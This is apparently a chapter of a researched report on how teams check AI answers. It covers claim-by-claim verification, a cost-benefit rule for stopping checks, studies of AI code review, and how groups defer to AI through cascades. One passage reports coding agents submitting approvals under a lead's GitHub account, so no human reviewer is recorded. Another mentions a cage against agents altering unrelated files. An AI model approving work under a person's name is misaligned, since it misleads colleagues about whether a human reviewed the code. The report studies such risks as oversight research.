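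An approval can be even less informative than this example suggests, because an agent may have submitted it. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the technical lead of a London start-up with three engineers describes running many coding agents through a personal GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, the company had 263 merges into its main code, not counting those by automated update tools, and every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using the lead's account.

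As the company intended, an agent reviewed a colleague's pull request, confirmed that the automated checks had passed and submitted the approval. Sometimes Manji had already decided to accept the change and the agent only passed on the decision. At other times Manji let the agent decide. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, and Manji kept no record of which were which.

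A colleague who sees the lead's name on an approval may therefore be less careful, assuming a senior engineer has read the code when perhaps no person has. Separate AI accounts would make this easier to notice. Manji points out that GitHub's own AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards a project's required number, though the reviewer's name at least shows that these came from an AI. The 27% comes from one small company's account of its own practice, so it doesn't show how common such approvals are elsewhere.

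Each of these merges had also passed the automated checks, so the approvals did not replace checking entirely. One of the company's two other engineers also used review agents, but validated their findings before deciding. Both engineers said review had mattered when it tested a change against something outside the "diff", the display of changed lines that reviewers normally read. In the outage, that would have meant looking at the database.

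Authors are in the best position to prevent the misunderstanding, because they act first. They can't know what the reviewer will do, but they can post the output of any test they have already run. A reviewer who finds no output then knows not to assume that there was a test. Nizamani and colleagues similarly recommend requiring members of student teams to attach test logs or document what they checked.

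## Doing the check and deciding how much is enough

Once a team knows who will check an AI answer, that person needs a check that could expose an error and a way to decide when to stop.

### Splitting an answer into claims

An AI answer usually contains several claims, and one check rarely covers them all. A workable procedure is to split the answer into claims, rank them by the harm each would do if wrong, choose for each important claim a check that could disprove it, and record the result.

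"ChatGPT says the connection limit is the cause" looks like a single claim, but anyone who acts on it relies on three:

| Claim | Harm if wrong | Check that could fail | Result in the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database has reached its connection limit | Small: a minute spent looking in the wrong place | Count the open connections | True |
| The open connections are busy with normal work | Large: the team treats a symptom and the outage goes on | List what each connection is waiting for | False: nearly all are waiting for one table |
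| Raising the limit will restore service | Large: more programs connect and wait for the same table | Try it on a test copy with the table locked | Not needed once the second claim fails |

The engineer checked only the first claim, by confirming that the database was full. That claim would have done little harm if false. It is better to check the second claim first, because the third depends on it.

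A check tests a claim only if its result would be different if the claim were false. One way to make sure of this is to write down, before running the check, what result would prove the claim wrong. For the claim "the connections are busy with normal work", that result is a long list of connections waiting for the same table. Someone who can't name such a result probably hasn't found a way to check the claim yet.

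The right check depends on the kind of claim. A programmer can test code on an edge case, an unusual input such as an empty file or a refund larger than the purchase. An analyst can reproduce a calculation from the original data, preferably by a different method, and a scientist can open a cited paper and look for the passage. When GPT-6 Astra presented Epoch's empty runs as a finding, someone could have caught the mistake by opening a few of the runs and looking at the token budget.

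The record can be two sentences long: "I listed the open connections at 14:06, and 97 of 100 are waiting for the orders table, which an update has locked since 13:20. The connection limit is not the cause." Colleagues can then build on the check instead of repeating it, or point out what it missed.

### Checks that miss the error

People often choose checks that are too general to find the error. In the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks, the researchers had the agent deliver code that violated a requirement but passed the supplied tests. Although the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

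Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, so the gap doesn't prove that looking for longer finds more defects. The seven advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A team choosing someone to check a database diagnosis should therefore probably ask whoever knows databases best, even if a colleague uses ChatGPT more.

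The experiment also offers some evidence that scepticism deepens checking. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice may account for part of the improvement. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with visibly failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One good answer may be enough to make people relax again, but these groups were very small, and over the whole experiment participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

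*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a survey and observation of developers in Bangladesh, is consistent with this. Among the 116 people surveyed, those who read AI-generated code carefully showed less automation bias and had accepted fewer bugs. Even careful readers missed bugs, though, since 99.1% of all respondents had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle one. And 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards.

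### Why checking is hard to stop

Someone writing a function generally knows when it is finished, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. If the check finds nothing, the function may have no errors, or the checker may have looked in the wrong place. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, makes this point in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026).

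Feigh uses "verification burden" to mean the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate, and links it to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) defines the burden similarly, as the labour of managing verification, including its workload and mental intensity. Feigh traces the underlying problem to 1985, when the engineer David Woods described a "responsibility-authority double bind" in which the machine makes the practical decisions but the person remains responsible for them.

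Finding an error adds work beyond the check itself, because someone then has to correct the answer and check it again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required. Checking is also discouraging, because someone may spend an hour on it only to confirm that nothing was wrong. In LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), Annie Vella, an engineer at Westpac New Zealand, says, "I don't think many people have ever enjoyed reviewing code."

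Checking is hardest when an AI helps people produce work they could not have produced themselves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) followed students and staff at a German university campus over six months. In the last wave, which had 23 participants, 47.8% of answers to the most complex mathematical problem were correct. Participants' belief that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, and they were less confident that they could prove it. The study shows that people can believe an answer without having a way to check it, but it was small and had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the gap.

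### A rule for stopping

If the work gives no sign of when to stop checking, the checker needs an outside rule. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *c* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *k* the effort the check takes, in the same units as *L*. Without the check, the team loses *pL* on average. With it, the team loses *p*(1 − *c*)*L* on average and spends *k*. The check is therefore worth doing when *pcL* is greater than *k*.

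Suppose a claim has an 8% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 60% of errors, and an uncaught error would lose the team ten hours. The check is worth doing if it takes less than 0.08 × 0.60 × 600 minutes, or about 29 minutes. *L* should include only the loss that catching the error would avoid, because the team has to correct the mistake either way. *k* should include any delay, which matters during an outage if everyone waits for the result.

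By the same rule, a second check is worth less than the first. If the first check finds nothing, the chance that the claim is wrong falls from 8% to about 3.4% (0.032 ÷ 0.952). Another check that catches 60% of the remaining errors is then worth 12 minutes, and a third is worth 5. If each check takes ten minutes, the team should do only two. This assumes that the second check can catch errors the first one missed, which rereading the same error log probably would not do.

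Few teams know these numbers precisely, but a rough range is often enough. If the chance of error in the example could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the check is worth between 7 and 72 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes two hours. In the outage, suppose the diagnosis has a 30% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong diagnosis would prolong the outage by an hour. If listing the connections would expose a wrong diagnosis 95% of the time, it is worth about 17 minutes and takes only one or two.

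A record of past checks helps with the estimates, but it understates the error rate because checks miss some errors. A team that found errors in 4 of its last 50 AI answers might put *p* at 8%, but if its checks catch only 60% of errors, the true rate is about 13%. People are also likely to overestimate *c*, because the programmers were confident about the defects they had missed. The programmers resolved 39% of silent defects, and at that rate the check in the first example is worth 19 minutes instead of 29.

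The rule uses averages, so it suits losses that a team can make up over many decisions. A mistake that would destroy the only copy of the data or injure somebody calls for more checking than the average alone would justify.

### Who pays for the check

Someone who posts an unchecked answer saves time by leaving the checking to colleagues. Suppose an engineer saves 30 minutes by posting ChatGPT's diagnosis instead of investigating, and six readers each spend ten minutes working out whether it is right. The readers lose 60 minutes in total, so the team is 30 minutes worse off. The engineer may do the same thing again because they see only the time they saved.

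The team breaks even if each reader spends five minutes checking. If one colleague does a ten-minute check and posts the result, and the others accept it, the team saves 20 minutes. More checks may still be worthwhile if a mistake would have serious consequences. But with the figures in the previous example, even if all six readers checked something different, only two of the six checks would save at least the ten minutes each one took.

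*AI Debt* compares unvalidated AI output to a loan that somebody other than the borrower often has to repay. Similarly, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the extra work a reviewer has to do when a pull request leaves out the reasons for a change, evidence that it works or the name of someone who will maintain it. Even a correct change can carry this debt, and an unfinished one can be easy to review if its author explains what it is for and where the doubts lie. The practitioners surveyed for the paper said they did not reject AI-written pull requests as such, but were more likely to postpone or refuse those that left the explaining and checking to them.

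The most extreme case of shifting the work of checking onto others is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) reports that the project shut down its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, after AI-generated reports took up the maintainers' time without producing valid findings.

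The stopping rule shows how maintainers can get into this position. A real security hole in such a program could do enormous damage, so even a 1% chance that a report is right may justify an hour's investigation. Someone who generates a report in two minutes can take up an hour of a maintainer's time, and a bounty gives them a reason to try again. Ending the bounty removes that reason but also stops rewarding people who investigate carefully. The case shows what happens when senders leave all the checking to recipients, but it provides little evidence about how well AI can find security flaws.

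Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts from discussions of "AI slop". One developer described a team that received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take each reviewer two and a half hours a day. Others complained of being the first human to look at the code. Their remedies included refusing changes of more than 500 lines and making authors review their own code first. The researchers found these discussions by searching for a pejorative term, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

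### How much more review AI code needs

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), by Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google, is a much larger study. It covers 3.52 million code changes made at one large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's tools recorded which parts an AI had written as developers worked. The comparison of review effort covers only changes in C++, a programming language common in software that has to run fast. AI-generated changes received 1.39 times as many comments overall and 1.92 times as many blocking threads, comments that the author must resolve before submitting the code. They also took 1.19 times as long to merge.

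These ratios don't adjust for size, and the AI-generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human-written changes. Reviewers may therefore have left fewer blocking comments per line of AI code, although a ratio of medians is only a rough comparison. Big changes take more work to review, and people accept wrong code more often when it is complex. Asking for smaller, simpler changes should help with both.

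Developers later reverted AI-generated changes at about 0.9 times the rate of human-written ones, so tests and reviewers seem to have caught most of the serious errors. Less visible problems still got through. By early 2026, compute use had grown about 5% more, and memory use about 8% more, for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by humans. A test that checks only whether code gives the right answer can't detect this inefficiency, so a team that cares about speed has to measure it separately.

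Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the level for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. The fall may reflect growing caution, but for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

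Agarwal and colleagues concluded that such records don't show the reasons for what they record, so they turned to what practitioners had written about code review. They used a language model to sort the arguments in 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then built a causal theory by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships. Its central claim is that the team, not AI, determines whether code gets better or worse, through its members' expertise and the way it organises review. The theory rests on opinions and still needs testing, but it is consistent with the Python experiment, in which knowledge of the subject mattered more than experience with AI.

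### Does AI still save time?

Checking can use up all the time an AI saves. Taipei Times (2026) contrasts two results. In a large study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices. The support tasks were standardised, so people could easily tell whether an answer was good. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects were about 19% slower with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

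The programming trial came out in July 2025, and today's agents can do far more, so its 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how fast anyone works now. Feigh notes that the programmers believed AI had made them faster, and that result may still hold. If people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, a sender's estimate of the time saved for the whole team deserves even less confidence.

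More recent evidence is less precise. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools, and report that verification took up most, though not all, of the time saved by generating the code. The saving should be largest where a quick check can settle the matter, and in that respect the outage is a good place to use ChatGPT. If the engineer had asked it for possible causes and then listed the open connections, even a wrong first suggestion would have wasted only a couple of minutes.

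### Looking first where the risk is

Reviewers can't examine every line of a large change with equal care, so they need a way to choose what to focus on. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) presents a process for this, designed with professional developers. In a first workshop, 17 participants listed 64 difficulties in reviewing AI-generated changes that span several files. When they voted on which groups of difficulties were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to trust. An AI presents risky and harmless parts of a change with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell which parts need closer attention.

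The resulting process has three levels. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then analyses individual files, and finally reads snippets of code. Risk ratings for each file and line show where to look more closely. The design also divides the change into chunks, offers a guided walk-through and lets the reviewer move between levels. It includes a "judge" and a "security cage". The cage is presumably there because the researchers worry that a poorly isolated agent can alter files or run commands unrelated to the proposed change.

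The researchers built a prototype and showed an animation of it to developers in a survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because an AI appeared to have written them. Of the remaining 43 respondents, about a third had taken part in the workshops. Among the 43, 63% expected the process to reduce their overall effort, and average ratings for the three levels ranged from 3.50 to 3.91 out of 5. The results suggest that developers like the idea, but the survey did not ask anyone to review code with the prototype, so it did not test whether the prototype helps them find errors.

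How useful the ratings are depends largely on where they come from. If a tool rates risk by the size of a change, raising a connection limit will look safe because it alters a single number. If an AI assigns the ratings, people will skim the parts where it failed to recognise a danger, which can lead to the same omission errors that pilots made when their automated aid gave no alert. Rating a change by the harm it could do and how hard it would be to undo makes the first problem less likely. Inspecting a few low-rated parts at random would give some protection against the second.

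Teams can use the three levels without special software, and the overview is most likely to help the outage team. Its main question is whether the change solves the right problem. A reviewer who asked that about the connection limit would never need to reach the line of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of the 322 who were asked how review had changed, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem.

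Better information about risk could also reduce how much a team needs to review. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes judging an AI system together with the people who oversee it, and reporting how much oversight it takes to reach a given reliability. In a comparison from this work, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, however, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. A plausible reason is that the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance, which a team choosing a model by accuracy alone would not notice.

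### What an AI reviewer can take over

Organisations disagree about whether people need to review code. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system, require human review of every pull request. Most teams fall between these two and could use an AI reviewer as a first check.

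In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how well such a check works. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own inspection. The models could read the surrounding code and write and run tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

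The reviewers caught more wrong patches at higher effort. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate of any model at any setting. The reviewers rarely rejected correct patches, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that made it fail.

These patches were hard to judge because they had all already passed a set of tests, so the models would presumably do better on ordinary mistakes. The labels are also open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behavior that the stricter tests checked for. Shen's company makes a tool that uses AI reviewers in this way, though the finding that no setting makes a strong gate does not help promote it.

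An Opus review cost about nine cents on average, so even a weak first check can be useful. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of agents' Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. If an AI reviewer accepts 45% of the wrong patches and rejects 9% of the correct ones, the share of wrong patches among those it accepts falls to about 9%. By the stopping rule, a person's check is then worth roughly half as much, provided the person is as likely to catch the remaining errors. It is still worth doing when a mistake would be serious.

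However, the AI's verdict can make the person's own check worse. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute had 416 people judge an AI's answers. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, and those with one of two AI assistants were right 61.7% or 64.5% of the time, depending on the assistant. But where the AI was wrong, assistance cut the share of mistakes people caught from 36.7% to 20.6%. If the same thing happens in code review, it would help to run a different check before opening the AI's review, for the same reason that a second nurse should look at the original order first.

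An AI reviewer may not relieve an overloaded team either. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said AI reviews improved the quality and speed of their work, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. One possible reason is that the most overloaded teams adopt AI reviewers first, which would hide a benefit. Another is that AI reviewers deal mainly with small defects and leave people the slower questions of design and purpose. Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher, told LeadDev that AI code will probably keep improving but its fit with the rest of a system will remain a problem.

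In the outage, an AI reviewer that sees only the proposed change can confirm that the new limit is a valid number. One with access to the database could list the open connections faster than an engineer could, if somebody asked it to find out whether the limit was the cause. People still have to ask for that check and take responsibility for the decision. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to run an AI review before they submit their code, which returns the first part of the checking work to the person who saved the time.

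## How a wrong AI answer becomes the group's answer

If nobody runs the right check, the whole team can come to believe the wrong diagnosis. After the engineer posts "ChatGPT says the connection limit is the cause," one colleague replies that this would explain the errors in the log. The other five write nothing. The engineer takes their silence for agreement and raises the limit. Half an hour later the stalled update finishes on its own and the database recovers, so the new limit seems to have worked. Someone writes "Cause: connection limit reached" in the ticket and closes it without mentioning ChatGPT.

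Months later the database stalls again. A new engineer searches the company's records and finds the ticket, an incident report and a troubleshooting guide, all of which give the limit as the cause. All three repeat the same chatbot's guess, which people copied from the ticket into the report and then from the report into the guide, but they look like separate sources.

The diagnosis gained support at each step, although nobody learned anything new about the database. The colleague who replied had looked in the log only for errors that fitted ChatGPT's answer. Anchoring is psychologists' term for the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears.

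The others' silence was also weak evidence. Suppose the diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right, and each of the six recipients has a 10% chance of running a check that would expose an error and reporting the result. If the diagnosis is wrong, the chance that nobody objects is 53% (0.9⁶). Hearing no objection should raise the team's confidence only from 90% to about 94%. If everyone knows that nobody checks, it should not raise their confidence at all.

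### Why people keep their doubts to themselves

A wrong answer can spread even if everyone is paying attention and reasoning sensibly. In an information cascade, which the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992, people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. At some point, someone can reasonably ignore their own evidence and follow the others. Others can't tell from that choice what evidence the person had, so the next person is in the same position.

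Suppose six engineers are choosing between two equally likely explanations, and each looks at different evidence that points to the right one 70% of the time. The first two blame the connection limit. The third has seen signs of a lock but sides with them, because that is one piece of evidence against two. The remaining three also blame the connection limit, whatever they have seen. A manager who counts six independent opinions would be 99.4% sure of the diagnosis, but the evidence behind the first two opinions justifies only 84%.

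An AI answer can start a cascade by itself. If the engineers think ChatGPT is right 90% of the time, someone with contrary evidence that is also 70% reliable should still put the chance that ChatGPT is right at 79%, and will probably say nothing. Combining two people's contrary evidence would lower that chance to 62%, and combining three people's would lower it to 41%. So three of the six engineers could together have enough evidence to reject the diagnosis, even though none of them has enough alone to object.

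In this simple model, people can announce only a verdict. In a real channel, they can also say what they have seen, as in "ChatGPT is probably right, but the errors started just after the orders update." The next person can reason from that observation, even though the sender agrees with the diagnosis. A team lead is therefore likely to learn more by asking "Has anyone seen anything that doesn't fit?" than by asking "Does everyone agree?"

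### Counting one source twice

Colleagues may also confirm an answer without adding any evidence. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the starting odds are even. One answer from it makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of its diagnosis. An equally reliable, independent confirmation multiplies the odds by nine again, making them 81 to 1. But if two colleagues got the same answer from the same model, the second adds no evidence and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

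| Support for the diagnosis | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| One answer from the model | 90% |
| Two colleagues with the same answer from the same model | 90% |
| Two answers, the second of which has a 50% chance of merely repeating the first | 94% |
| Two independent confirmations | 98.8% |

The third row is probably the most realistic for two people who separately ask the same chatbot. It can give them different answers, but its training is the same for both, and both people probably gave it the same log. Even this partial overlap removes more than half the benefit of a second opinion.

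Double counting does the most damage when contrary evidence arrives. Suppose somebody lists the open connections and finds a lock, which would happen 95% of the time if ChatGPT's diagnosis is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right. A team that was 90% confident in the diagnosis should now be 32% confident. A team that had reached 98.8% by counting the same answer twice would still be 81% confident, and might dismiss the lock as a side effect.

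A second source is useful if it could be right when the first is wrong, as the list of open connections could be. Another company's model may have different weaknesses, but it would also miss the lock if given only the log.

### Do groups follow AI more than individuals do?

In the flight simulations, a second crew member made no detectable difference to the number of errors. Groups that discuss a decision might do better, or they might persuade each other to accept the machine's answer. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants, saw an algorithm's predictions, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They first practised on other cases and saw where the algorithm went wrong. The groups then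 discussed six cases in a chatroom and had to reach a consensus on each.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the small difference in accuracy between them could easily be chance. The algorithm was right about only 57% of the defendants, so groups lost most of what they gained from its right predictions by also following its wrong ones. If the model were right 90% of the time and people responded to its right and wrong answers as they did here, groups would reach about 72% accuracy and individuals 61%, but groups would still accept 68% of the model's wrong answers.

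In the chat logs, some groups opened their discussion with the algorithm's prediction, and some used it to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Such tie-breaking could explain nearly all of the difference between groups and people working alone. Suppose each member would follow the algorithm as often as people working alone did, groups of three go with their majority, and pairs that disagree go with the algorithm. With the experiment's 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, groups would then follow the algorithm 74% of the time overall and 65% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 73% and 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed.

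That match doesn't prove that the groups decided this way, but it does show that groups can rely on a machine more than individuals do without any member trusting it more. It also suggests that when people in a meeting disagree about an AI answer, they should check it and never let it break the tie, though nobody has tested this rule.

Groups' one clear advantage was greater confidence when they correctly overturned a wrong prediction. Their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. An engineer who doubts ChatGPT may find it easier to delay a change if one colleague shares the doubt.

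The task probably exaggerates how much a technical team would defer, because engineers can check facts by querying a database. Members of the chatroom could not look up whether a defendant had reoffended, so when they disagreed they could only exchange opinions.

### Quiz teams that were hard to mislead

Live quiz tournaments produced a very different result. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams and recorded 1,440 decisions. On each question, the players conferred and agreed on an answer before they saw the answers of two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores. They then decided what to submit.

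Teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time, and were wrong and failed to adopt an AI's right answer 3.9% of the time. These rates represent a few dozen decisions at most, so the gap between them matters less than how low both are. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their own first answers and 59.4% for an AI picked at random.

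Several differences could explain why these teams did so much better than the chatroom groups. Their members were experts, and they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Quiz players can also often recognise a right answer when they see it, which gives them a quick check. The teams also learned from experience. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. A team of database specialists who handle outages together every month may resemble the quiz players more than the strangers in the chatroom.

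Even these teams were vulnerable to false confirmation. When one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer, players failed to adopt the right answer more often, 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. An engineer who wrongly suspects the connection limit during an outage, and then gets the same answer from ChatGPT, would be in the same position as a team whose mistake an AI has confirmed.

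### When several advisers agree

A team that doubts one AI answer may ask several systems and follow the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people, who worked alone. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They answered once, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and then answered again.

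Using three AIs instead of one improved accuracy in two of the three tasks. In income prediction, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Using five AIs brought no significant improvement over one in any task. Whether the AIs agreed with each other mattered more. When all three AIs contradicted a correct initial income prediction, people kept it only 21% of the time. When one of the three agreed with it, they kept it 60% of the time. The corresponding figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating.

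Giving in was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than split ones. But agreement is persuasive whether or not the advisers are independent. All the AIs for a given task had learned from the same 500 cases, and Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could copy an AI to create an "artificial majority". A team can do this by accident if an engineer asks ChatGPT the same question in three separate windows, because the answers come from the same model and are likely to share its errors.

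Advice from a colleague can also lead people to reject correct AI answers. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some of the 428 participants in the first experiment also saw another person's opinion on every review. They took longer and accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones, so their accuracy did not change significantly.

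The quality of the advice explains part of this. One set of advisers agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. The AI was right on 75% of them, so these advisers could have been right on at most 55%. Frequent disagreement makes people more sceptical, but it helps them find errors only if the adviser disagrees when the AI is wrong.

In a second experiment with 516 people, the extra opinion had similar effects whether participants were told it came from another AI or from a person. People evidently responded to the agreement or disagreement and gave little weight to its source. This is a problem in a team where several people's opinions may come from the same chatbot.

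In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for another person's opinion whenever they wanted one. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong AI answers without rejecting more right ones, but only if the person they asked usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the result is another reason to take a specific doubt to one colleague instead of the whole channel.

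None of these advisers had any facts that the participant lacked, so the experiments don't test the most promising kind of second source.

### Should a team talk before it sees the AI's answer?

Because of anchoring, a team has a reason to discuss a problem before looking at the AI's answer. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared discussing first with seeing the AI's answer first. They gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot with prepared answers, 13 of them correct. The chatbot got the first nine puzzles right so that students would trust it before it made a mistake.

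Every student first wrote down a private answer to each puzzle. Some teams of four then discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer, after which they saw the chatbot's answer and had another minute to reconsider their own. Other teams saw the chatbot's answer straight away and had two minutes to discuss it. The remaining students worked alone with the chatbot.

Teams that saw the AI's advice first finished with 78.95% of the puzzles right, teams that talked first with 75%, and individuals with 69.14%. The teams that talked first were less often misled by wrong advice but more often rejected right advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that these teams had convinced themselves of an answer during discussion and were reluctant to give it up.

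The difference between the teams that talked first and those that saw the AI's answer first is far too small to settle the question. It is less than one puzzle per team, and there were very few teams (the text mentions six, but the statistics fit seven). The teams that talked first also had half as long to consider the AI's answer, which may have led them to reject good advice. The teams that saw the AI's answer first had also started with better private answers (58% right against 50%).

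The results from teams that talked before using the chatbot are more reliable, because their accuracy was measured at each stage. Half of their private answers were right. Discussion raised this to 58%, and the chatbot then raised it to 75%, above the chatbot's own 68%. A team that writes down its views before consulting the AI can see what the AI's answer changed and ask whether the change was justified.

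This is the best argument for collecting individual views first. In the outage, each person could take thirty seconds to write down a suspected cause and one observation before anyone posts ChatGPT's answer. If two of them mention the orders update, the team knows what to look at. If the AI's answer is already in the channel, people can no longer judge the cause independently, but they can still report what they noticed before reading it.

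None of these experiments compared teams that wrote down individual views with teams that did not. The quiz teams' success is consistent with the practice because they committed to an answer in advance, but they did so as a group. Participants in the panel experiment recorded their own answers first and still gave up most of them when three AIs disagreed with them. Written views preserve evidence that a cascade would hide, but people can still abandon those views under pressure.

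### Asking someone to disagree

A team can assign someone to object to an AI answer when nobody else does. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this job to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. In their study, 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members made private predictions, saw an algorithm's prediction, discussed the case and then voted.

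Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, the chatbot argued against either the algorithm or the group's majority. It either posted a few questions at the start or took part in the discussion throughout. Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the algorithm throughout significantly improved accuracy, and the result barely passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is nearly one in five.

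Also, none of the four versions of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed the algorithm when it was wrong, though a technical team would want that reduction most. The researchers had trained the algorithm without any Black defendants who had few previous offences, so it was especially unreliable about them. The improvement in accuracy came mainly from the other cases.

Members of groups that used the successful version wrote longer discussions, but rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. Some lost patience when the chatbot repeated itself. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." If a team lead introduces a devil's advocate, people will probably dislike the meeting even if the decision is better.

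A current model would argue more skilfully than GPT-3.5, but an advocate that opposes every AI answer would still object to the right ones as firmly as the wrong ones. The group can't tell from the objection alone which answers are wrong, so it helps only if it leads somebody to evidence. Chiang and colleagues also cite research in which people who argued for a view they did not hold were less persuasive than real dissenters and worried about whether the group would accept them.

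Assigning someone a question to investigate may work better than assigning them a position to argue. One person in the outage channel could be responsible for asking, "If the limit isn't the cause, what would we expect to see?" and then looking for it. That person doesn't have to pretend to disagree and is free to report that the AI was right. Nobody has tested this approach against an ordinary devil's advocate.

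### Errors that got past professional teams

The best-documented examples of AI errors that passed through a whole team come from consulting. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on the welfare system by Deloitte, which it had agreed to pay 440,000 Australian dollars. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system.

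Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the report was published. Deloitte and the government department had both missed them. Rudge noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside the professor's field. Any reader could have searched for the title, but someone unfamiliar with the professor's work would have had less reason to doubt it.

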